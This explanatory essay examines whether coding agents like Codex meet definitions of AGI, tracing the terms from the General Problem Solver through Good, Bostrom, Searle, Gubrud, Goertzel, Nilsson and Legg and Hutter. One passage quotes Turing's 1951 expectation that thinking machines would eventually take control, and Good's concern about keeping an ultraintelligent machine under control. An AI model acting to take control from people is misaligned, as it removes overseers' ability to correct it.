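# Does an autonomous coding agent count as AGI? The dispute over what AGI and ASI mean

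## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks rather than one kind. People disagree about how wide the range has to be and how well the system has to perform across it. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans in practically every field. The term AGI was once used only in technical papers. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that by September 2026 it had influenced trillions of dollars in investment, while its meaning had shifted.

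The dispute took its present form in late 2025, when coding agents became much more useful. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code in a loop until it meets a goal. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that such agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). People began to give them whole programming jobs, specifying little more than the result they wanted. Some observers say that a system able to do this is AGI. Others reply that this makes the term less demanding. A third group thinks the term has become more demanding, and that people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

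### One job, from request to finished library

In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave a coding agent a job of this kind and published every prompt he typed, in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (2025). JustHTML is a parser, a program that turns the text of a web page into a structure that other software can work with. Parsing is harder than it sounds because many web pages contain errors. The HTML5 standard specifies exactly how to handle each kind of error, and a public test suite, html5lib-tests, checks whether a parser follows the rules. Emil Stenström had spent a couple of months building JustHTML in Python, also with coding agents. Willison wanted the same library in JavaScript with as little effort as possible.

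Willison used Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, with the model GPT-5.2. Codex CLI is a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. He put Stenström's code and the tests on his machine, made an empty folder for the new library, and started the agent with a setting that lets it act without asking permission.

Willison's first prompt specified the result he wanted. The library had to be in JavaScript, pass the full test suite, offer programmers much the same commands as the Python version, and depend on no other software. He also told the agent to begin by reading the Python code and writing a plan. The agent divided its plan into milestones, and Willison added one more, an early version that could handle a single simple page. He had the agent build that version and set up a test to run automatically on every saved change. Then he typed "OK do the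 rest, commit and push often" and went out to buy a Christmas tree.

From there the agent decided how to divide up the code, what to write next and what to repair. It found and fixed a bug that wrongly ended paragraphs at line breaks. It also wrote extra tests for features such as searching a page for particular elements, and added them to the automatic checks. Willison watched the list of saved changes on his phone. He stepped in once, when the agent paused because his $20-a-month account had used up its allowance. After the allowance reset, he typed "Keep going". At 9:30 that evening the agent posted a summary and stopped. Willison used two more prompts to get a demonstration page and the documentation. The project took about four and a half hours and eight prompts, and produced 9,000 lines of JavaScript.

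The agent used a test suite to check whether it had finished. Willison puts the suite at 9,200 tests. The agent's closing summary covers 8,905 of them, of which the library passed 8,892 and the agent skipped 13, all involving scripts inside pages. Nobody had to judge the parser's quality, because the people who wrote the tests had already specified what it should do. Willison concludes that if a problem can be reduced to a robust test suite, an agent will very probably solve it eventually. The agent also had a complete working version in another language, and Willison calls the result a straight port. He makes no claim about AGI.

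The agent worked almost entirely without direction for the long stretch after Willison told it to "do the rest". Before that, he had approved a plan, added a step to it and asked for automatic testing, so he steered some of the method as well as stating the goal.

Other programmers got similar results. Three days later, Willison's *swift-justhtml* (2025) listed an OCaml parser by Anil Madhavapeddy and a Swift one that Kyle Howells had built with the same technique against the same tests. The port is also modest by later standards. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, a newsletter essay from mid-2026, cites a trial by the research group Epoch in which the model Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours on a software package that would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks.

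### Generality, performance level and autonomy

Narrow AI does only one kind of task, even if it does that task well. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* gives the examples of systems that translate, predict protein structures or play games, each of which performs well at its own task but can't apply what it has learned to others. Generality, the opposite of narrowness, is roughly how many different kinds of task a system can do. Performance level is separate from generality, and is how well the system does a task compared with humans.

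A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but does only arithmetic, so it has superhuman performance and almost no generality. Musser describes the first large language models as the opposite, barely articulate yet general, following an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that has learned to do it will attempt almost any request put into words. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with those models. Other researchers Musser interviewed think even current models don't deserve to be called "general".

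Part of that disagreement arises because counting the tasks a system can do requires a pass mark for each one. The "Levels of AGI" framework, by Morris and colleagues from Google DeepMind, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. An early language model is very general if the pass mark is low, but it can do hardly anything at the level of a competent professional. Generality and performance are distinct measures, but a statement about generality means little without a stated level of performance.

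Autonomy, the third measure, is how far a system works without a person directing its steps. Computer scientists studied it long before language models existed. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as a computer system that acts autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives, where autonomy means acting without the intervention of humans or other systems. His simplest example is a thermostat, which senses a room's temperature and turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if the temperature is fine. It works unsupervised, but it has only one task, and a person with a thermometer and a switch could do that task equally well. It is therefore autonomous without being general or especially good at what it does. Wooldridge doesn't consider it intelligent, a word he reserves for agents with flexible autonomy, which respond in time to changes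 around them, take the initiative in pursuing a goal, and can deal with other agents.

Autonomy and generality also vary separately in more elaborate machines. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate several systems on scales from 0 to 5. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, since it needs no driver but does nothing except drive. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, and someone else might move any of them by a point, but it is hard to dispute that the car is more autonomous and less general than the chatbot.

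Autonomy also differs from the other two measures in that a person can often turn it up or down. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision, holding an agent's model and tools fixed and varying only how much the user has to be involved. Willison made this kind of decision when he started Codex in the mode that skips approvals. If he had left approvals on, the agent would have been less autonomous but just as capable, because the same model could have written the same parser while he confirmed its actions.

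### The delegated-goal criterion

A delegated goal is an outcome that a person asks for without saying how to reach it. Wooldridge's chapter refers to an agent's "design objectives", while the later definition in lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) uses "delegated objectives". The later term suits newer machines. A thermostat's maker decides what it is for, whereas Willison gave Codex an objective of his own, a JavaScript version of JustHTML.

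Under the proposal at issue, the delegated-goal criterion, **a system is AGI if it takes a delegated goal and works out and completes the intermediate steps without direction.** The investment firm Sequoia Capital published the best-known statement of this criterion in its essay *2026*, which equates AGI with "the ability to figure things out" and names coding agents as the first example.

The criterion requires both high autonomy and a fair amount of what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call goal complexity, which they put on a separate scale. A system at the bottom of that scale pursues a single aim fairly directly, while one near the top breaks a complex goal into many subgoals and has to balance and order them. A thermostat runs on its own but fails the criterion because it has no intermediate steps to work out.

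The criterion leaves generality open. "Takes a delegated goal" could mean one sort of goal or any goal that a person might reasonably hand over. Hardly anyone would call AlphaGo AGI, but it arguably qualifies under the first reading, because a person asks it to win a game and it finds the moves. The second reading is far more demanding, and even a smooth port of a software library is evidence about only one sort of goal.

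The weaker reading also makes the criterion very close to the ordinary meaning of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no accepted definition of that word either, but OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". If that is enough for AGI, any working agent is AGI, which makes one of the two terms redundant.

The word "delegated" is meant to leave out the question of where the goal comes from. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) separates directed autonomy, which is how much a system can do once told to act, from behavior that the system starts by itself. By that standard, a machine could finish enormous jobs and still be minimally agentic. Codex, for example, did not start working on HTML until Willison typed a prompt. People who think general intelligence includes wanting things will therefore find the criterion too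 weak, however wide the range of goals. Its supporters can answer that software engineers are not hired to choose their company's aims either.

Whether the criterion is right comes down to two questions, which arguments about coding agents often run together.

- Is this kind of autonomy **sufficient** for AGI? If so, any system that has it qualifies, and nothing further needs checking. A system that carries out delegated goals in one field and is helpless in the next would be a counterexample.
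- Is it **necessary**? If so, no system without it qualifies, however much it knows. Here the counterexample would be a system that gives excellent answers on every subject but needs a person to choose each next step.

Sequoia's essay treats autonomy as sufficient for AGI. Agüera y Arcas's position implies that it isn't necessary, since the early language models he counts as AGI carried out no long jobs by themselves. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes autonomy necessary but far from sufficient. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) takes a similar position. It argues that many people use AGI to mean high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence combined, which so far are found together only in humans. The "Levels of AGI" framework treats autonomy as neither necessary nor sufficient. *Definitional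 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the framework grades autonomy separately, as a feature of how people and systems work together, and doesn't make it a condition of any level.

Someone can deny that Codex is AGI while agreeing that AGI would have to be able to do what Codex did. Someone else can hold that AGI arrived years before Codex, which would make the port irrelevant.

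### Lowered or raised

People were making two complaints about the term AGI by September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and the company's president welcomed the "AGI era".

The first is that companies have weakened the definition of AGI until their current products meet it. Buck (2026), in *Money for nothing*, suggested that the bar for general intelligence "simply came down to meet the general public halfway". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* argues in more detail that an outsider could check the charter's definition, but that the president offered a personal judgment in its place at the launch. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose objections appear in Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), said that Astra still falls short of conventional definitions. He acknowledged real progress in areas such as programming but saw no evidence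 of similar progress in all areas. In the terms above, his objection is mostly about generality.

The second complaint is about performance level. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean "what I would think of as ASI", or something else, such as consciousness. On this view, a system that does a great many things passably well has already met the old standard for AGI, and critics who wait for it to beat experts at everything have replaced that standard with the one for superintelligence.

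Both complaints assume that AGI once had a definite threshold. Musser gives some reason to doubt this, since some older definitions were met several years ago and others require faculties that today's systems still lack.

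## Planning programs and the idea of superintelligence, 1957 to 1998

About forty years before anyone used the term AGI, researchers had a program that could work out its own steps toward a goal. The idea of a machine that outthinks every human is slightly older than that program.

### Working out steps from a goal

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. They described the program in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) and in a conference paper that the magazine *Computers and Automation* printed in July 1959.

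Newell, Shaw and Simon define a problem as a situation in which someone wants an outcome and does not immediately know how to attain it. Delegated goals are problems in this sense.

GPS works with objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In a mathematical proof the objects are statements and the operators are rules of inference. Solving a problem means finding a sequence of operators that leads from the object at hand to the desired one. GPS looks for that sequence mainly by **means-ends analysis**, which goes roughly like this:

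1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
2. Choose an operator that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the operator fits the current state, apply it. If it doesn't, set a subgoal of reaching a state that it does fit, and start again at step 1 for that subgoal.
4. Compare the new state with the goal, and repeat until no difference remains.

Step 3 can restart the whole procedure, so a subgoal can have subgoals of its own. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrate this with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school but has a car that won't work.

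| What the parent wants | What is missing | What would supply it | Why that doesn't work yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The son at nursery school | Distance to cover | The car | The car won't work |
| A working car | A new battery | A repair shop | The shop doesn't know about the problem |
| A shop that knows | Communication | A telephone | |

The parent telephones the shop, has the battery replaced and drives to school, but thinks of these steps in the reverse order. Nobody told the parent to make a phone call, and a phone call has no obvious connection with nursery school. The parent works out that it is needed by starting from the goal and asking, at each stage, what stands in the way.

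The nursery-school case is an example of everyday reasoning that GPS did not solve. The program's creators said only that the case gave "some hope" that GPS might manage common-sense thinking. Their worked problems came from mathematics. In one, GPS had to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using twelve rules for rewriting logical statements. It first moved R from the left to the right with a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". The other half of the statement still had "implies" where the goal had "or". GPS tried one rule for changing this, but dropped it because applying it would first require an equally hard change. Another rule, which rewrites "A implies B" as "not-A or B", produced "(P or Q) and R", since the two nots in front of P cancel out. GPS then swapped P and Q to reach the goal. The solution took 16 goals and subgoals.

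The same paper treats computer programming as a problem of this form. The objects are possible contents of the computer's memory, and the operators are instructions. The programmer must find a sequence of instructions that takes the memory from a given starting state to one with the required features. Newell, Shaw and Simon didn't report any programs written by GPS, but they outlined the kind of job that Willison gave Codex 66 years later.

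### Why a program named "general" was not general

Newell, Shaw and Simon called GPS general because they had separated its problem-solving methods from any particular subject. The methods that handled logic could also handle trigonometry, where a proof that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1 took 33 goals and subgoals. "General" described how they organized the program, which is a narrower meaning than the name suggests. GPS depended heavily on people for the range of tasks it could do.

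Before GPS could work on a new subject, someone had to describe that subject to it. For logic, people supplied the twelve operators, six kinds of difference, a table showing which operators affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by importance. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought GPS could fairly easily work out the table for itself by comparing the two sides of each rule. Even then, a person would have to decide what counted as an object, an operator or a difference.

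Entering the necessary knowledge by hand is manageable in logic, where twelve rules cover every possible step. It is much harder for an everyday problem such as getting a child to nursery school. The parent already knows that cars cover distance, that a dead car may need a battery, and that repair shops stock batteries. Somebody would have had to enter all of this into the General Problem Solver, along with whatever else could go wrong on the trip.

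Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, still thought GPS was a landmark. Its programmers could tell it what kinds of things to try without knowing which would work, so it could solve problems they did not know how to solve. But in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he also pointed out that people had to give it "advice" about when one state was likely to be better than another. He compared its search to climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upward. The climber can end up on a small peak and never reach the summit, because getting there would mean going down first.

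The number of possible solutions also grew too fast with their length. If any of the twelve logic rules could apply at every step, there would be 12 possible one-step solutions, 144 with two steps and nearly 3 million with six. Means-ends analysis avoids most of these by trying only operators relevant to the current difference, but it looks just one step ahead.

To help with this, GPS had a planning method that removed some details from a problem, solved the simpler version, and used that solution as an outline for the original. If the outline splits a six-step problem into two three-step problems, the number of possibilities in the example above falls from nearly 3 million to 3,456. But the outline could fail. In Newell, Shaw and Simon's example, the first plan failed and the second succeeded. They described problem solving as a "battle of selection techniques against a space of possibilities"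 that keeps growing exponentially.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992) concluded in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that the attempt to produce "general intelligence" by programming a computer with rules and facts had failed, and that only a few diehards would deny it. Dreyfus had been attacking the field since the 1960s and was not a neutral judge. But his wording shows that people were already using general intelligence as the standard for AI before they had the abbreviation AGI.

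GPS, like AlphaGo, meets the delegated-goal criterion only if handling one kind of goal is enough. The criterion therefore needs its stricter reading, because finding steps within a world that people have described by hand does not make a program general.

A supporter of the criterion can reply that coding agents differ here, since Willison didn't give Codex a table of HTML errors and the operations that repair them. The difference is real, but the test suite provided some of the same information, because each failing test showed one way the current library fell short of the goal. So when an agent finishes a job, it is worth asking how much of the description people had to supply.

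The case for treating the ability as necessary for AGI is stronger. Minsky argues that nobody can solve a really hard problem without breaking it into problems they can solve, so reasonable intelligence must include the ability to invent subproblems. If he is right, a system that always needs a person to choose the next step lacks an important part of intelligence.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

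In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might think better than we do (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Even if people kept such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he wrote, we should "feel greatly humbled". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes another passage from that year, in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control.

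The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, turned this into a definition and an argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition requires complete generality, at least in intellectual work, and performance well above the best human at everything, but it doesn't mention autonomy.

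Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes most of Good's argument. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than its human designers and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could design a still better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

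Good's argument has a gap because it compares the machine with individual people, while computers are usually the work of large teams. A machine could be better than every engineer at a company and still not match the company as a whole. Running many copies of the machine might close that gap. Even then, the argument doesn't establish how fast the explosion would be, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

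An intelligence explosion could begin with a system that is neither ultraintelligent by Good's definition nor especially general. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start one, even if it were hopeless at history or law.

### Bostrom's superintelligence

The definition of ASI used today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote it in 1997. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. "Practically every field" is slightly weaker than Good's "all the intellectual activities", so a machine could still qualify if humans remained better in one or two fields.

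Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can. The first reason is that they are not intellects, and the second is that they perform much worse than a single human brain in many fields. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Bostrom allows that a superintelligence could be a network of computers, so having many parts does not disqualify a system. The second reason also excludes a machine that beats the best scientists at research but does much worse than an ordinary person in many other fields.

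Bostrom treated human-level AI as a separate, earlier stage. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after it, partly because AIs would help to build better AIs, as Good had argued, and partly because one machine might be able to copy another's skills without repeating the training. Faster hardware would also help, since running a human-level system on ever faster processors would produce what he called "weak superintelligence", with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed.

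His 1998 definition of superintelligence is explicit, but he never explicitly defines human-level AI, the stage below it that people would later call AGI. He estimates when human-level AI might arrive from the processing power of the brain, using two methods. Multiplying the number of neurons by their connections and signals gives about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, while scaling up from what the retina does gives about 10<sup>14</sup>. These figures might help predict when computers would be powerful enough, but no one can use them to judge whether a particular system has reached human level.

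### Searle's "strong AI"

Bostrom's definition also leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. "Strong AI", which people often use as another name for AGI, originally concerned a similar question. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the term, defined strong AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) as the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He accepted weak AI, by which he meant the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, not narrow AI.

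Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching one set of symbols with another. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

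Some critics replied that the whole system understands Chinese, including the rules and the paper, even if the man inside doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. His critics can say that this begs the question, because a system that understands Chinese might exist in his head without him knowing.

Whether or not Searle is right, his argument sets no limit on what a computer can do. He assumes that the answers from the room are perfect. Even if a machine met any standard of generality, performance or autonomy, he would still deny that its program alone gave it a mind. The phrase "strong AI" soon acquired a looser meaning, though. Bostrom wrote that the slow progress of the 1970s and 1980s did not show that "strong AI is dead", and he was referring to what machines would be able to do.

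## What AGI meant to the people who coined it, 1997 to 2014

Bostrom did not define the human-level stage he expected before superintelligence. Two other people soon arrived at the same name for it. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote about "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Shane Legg suggested the phrase around 2002, when a former employer needed a book title.

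### Gubrud's replacement for the human brain

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) worried about arms races. His main subject was molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that could build weapons from individual molecules and copy themselves. If assemblers could copy themselves every fifteen minutes, a country that started fifteen minutes late would have half as many as its rival, so each side would have strong reason to start first.

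Gubrud argued that advanced AI could cause similar trouble even without assemblers, because people were what limited military production. They get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". Computers had already taken over many lines of work, but "a general replacement for the human brain" did not exist.

He called that replacement AGI and defined it as AI whose complexity and speed "rival or surpass" those of the human brain. It can gather general knowledge and reason with it, and people can use it in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems would not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

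His argument depends on this definition being broad. If an army still needs people for a few kinds of decisions, those people can slow it down or refuse.

"Rival or surpass" covers both human-level and superhuman systems, and Gubrud had little reason to separate them. He thought a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably exceed human capability, because it would never need a break, could use databases and fast processors directly, and could be copied without educating each copy for 20 years. He also expected real AI systems to develop in "varied and unexpected forms" and bypass human equivalence, so there might never be a moment when a machine was only as good as a person.

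Using AGI for superhuman systems, as some people now do, therefore fits the earliest definition known to Goertzel, who later popularized the term. But that definition doesn't require a system to be superhuman, because rivaling the brain is enough.

Willison's JavaScript port covers one small part of one industry. Codex would meet Gubrud's definition only if it, or something like it, could also run a mine, fly a plane and plan a battle. Gubrud's view of autonomy, though, was close to the delegated-goal criterion. The war machine he feared didn't have to choose its own wars, only to let commanders order it into action "without delay or resistance".

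### A better title than "Real AI"

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did not know about Gubrud's paper when he began using the term. As Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin, a software developer, were editing a book about AI with broad capabilities at and beyond the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less.

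In August 2002, Voss published *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter from the forthcoming book, then titled *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Springer published the book in November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date and without "Real AI" in the title.

Another candidate was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same idea. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting name for existing systems such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which he called "a rather strong chess player". He also objected that Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning in philosophy.

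One attraction of the new term was its link to psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Pei Wang, another contributor to the book, also traces the concept of AGI to *g*.

The comparison may not hold for coding agents, because a machine's abilities need not be correlated the way a person's are. In humans, *g* is a correlation between abilities, so a good score on one test is evidence about the rest. A person who could write a correct HTML parser in an afternoon could very likely also plan a trip or learn bookkeeping. Deep Blue played chess at the level of the world champion and could do nothing else, so success at one difficult task is much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's.

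### Learning problems that nobody built in

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a previously unnamed body of research. It differed from other AI research in aiming to engineer general intelligence in the short term. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a later volume also describes AGI as a kind of research and development. Researchers can work toward the same goal without agreeing on what would count as reaching it, so a name for their field does not need to include a test for success.

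The preface also describes the systems that the field hoped to build. "Loosely speaking", they would have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and be able to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created. Goertzel and Pennachin warned that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term".

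They had considered "human-level intelligence" but rejected it because humans are much better at some tasks than others, which makes "human level" hard to apply to a machine designed differently. In the book's opening chapter, "Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence," Pennachin and Goertzel add that human intelligence isn't all that general. For example, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation.

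In the opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel also wrote that any mind probably needs to break goals into subgoals, as the General Problem Solver (GPS) did. But they denied that GPS had solved general problems, because "there is no learning involved". Their view implies that the delegated-goal criterion, working out the intermediate steps to a goal, is probably necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient.

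Goertzel and Pennachin may have meant more by "autonomous self-control" than working without supervision. The chapter describes a program that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions", which sounds like a system with aims of its own. But the system they were building, the Novamente AI Engine, was meant to help people analyze data. They expected it to become "an autonomous AGI system" after a period of teaching, with the job of assisting humans.

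Goertzel and Pennachin sketched a conversation in which a user asks Novamente about Chinese-speaking residents of African nations who send their children to schools in South America. Novamente can't follow the sentence and asks the user to rephrase it, so the user types a formal query of eight lines. The system then checks what one of the lines means before it produces a file. They called the example speculative, and they may have had an early version of Novamente in mind. But they were still willing to illustrate an AGI project with a system that would understand less English than any chatbot of 2026.

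In the JustHTML job, the agent controlled its own work for hours after being told to "do the rest", which meets at least part of their condition of autonomous self-control. The job did not test self-understanding, and it involved one kind of problem in one context.

Learning is the hardest condition to judge. OpenAI had not built GPT-5.2 for this port, so in that sense the problem was new, but the rules of HTML5 are old and public, and programmers had written many parsers before. The agent learned from each failing test during the job, but the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, did not change. Another session would keep nothing from the job except what the agent had saved in its files. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a system that gets better at solving novel types of problems as it gains experience with them, and the port gives little evidence of that.

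Voss's chapter emphasizes learning even more. He defines general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything" and wants a system that improves its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. Goertzel (2007) elsewhere described an AGI as a system that can reflect on itself, learn creatively and adapt. These descriptions are similar to the one in the preface, but a machine could meet one and not another.

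The book's contributors even disagreed about what intelligence was. Goertzel defined it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He made both nouns plural so that a chess program would not count. Wang defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that needs infinite computing power. It is among the most intelligent programs in the book by Goertzel's definition, but it is not intelligent at all by Wang's because it never has to make do with limited resources. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that they had not tried to impose a common understanding on the contributors.

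### Any of thousands of jobs

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, used the phrase "human-level AI", which Goertzel disliked. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He proposed an "employment test", quoted in the newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs machines can do acceptably. His lecture slides on the test list computer programmer alongside jobs such as receptionist, financial examiner, and maid and housekeeping cleaner.

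Thousands of narrow programs, one for each job, could automate most jobs without any of them being general. Nilsson argued against that approach and called instead for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. His goal differs from ordinary automation mainly in requiring that the system be educable, so it doesn't need to know every job at the start.

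Goertzel (2014), in a survey also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, reviewed several ways to define AGI and adopted Nilsson's goal as the best that researchers could agree on at that stage. That goal was based on human jobs, although Goertzel had argued seven years earlier that "human-level" was too hard to define. He described the field's aim as general intelligence "comparable to, and ultimately perhaps greater than, that of human beings". Like Gubrud's definition, this includes superhuman systems without requiring them.

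By Nilsson's standard, the JustHTML port is evidence about only part of one job out of thousands. A programmer also has to find out what a client needs, whereas Willison had a finished Python version and a test suite to work from. The standard of performance is easier to meet, because Nilsson asked for acceptable work, and a library that passes 8,892 tests is surely acceptable. A supporter of Codex would have to show that people could teach the same system to be a receptionist, a financial examiner and, if the list is meant literally, a cleaner.

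Physical jobs are a problem for any agent that exists only as software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, discusses several practical tests for AGI, two of which require a robot. In one, the robot has to work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine, the coffee and the right buttons. In the other, which Goertzel proposed in 2012, a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes as humans do and earns a degree. MIRI thinks the university test is probably harder than the coffee test, and Nilsson's employment test harder still. Codex can't attempt the coffee test because it has no robot body, though a robot could conceivably pass that test without being able to write code.

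### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter tried to replace such tests with mathematics. They had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they took ten that psychologists and other experts had given for humans and summarized what these had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

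To turn this into a number, they first needed a way to give an agent a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude any agent that can't understand language. They chose a reward signal, a number that measures how good the agent's current situation is, and left the agent to discover what earns the reward. People train dogs in much the same way. The dog always wants the treat, but the trainer decides whether it has to sit or roll over to get one.

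The measure adds up the agent's performance in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- **π** is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a job. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
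- **V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>** is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** means that the results for all the environments in E are added together, and **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

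E is infinite, so the environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter's weighting rewards agents that, on average, make this kind of guess.

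A toy version with three environments shows how the measure scores specialists. The environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist is perfect in the most complex environment and poor in the other two, while a generalist is mediocre in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's reward | Generalist's contribution |
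|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Complex | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| **Total** | | | **0.20** | | **about 0.44** |

The generalist gets more than twice the specialist's score without being excellent at anything. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that records how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. They point out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

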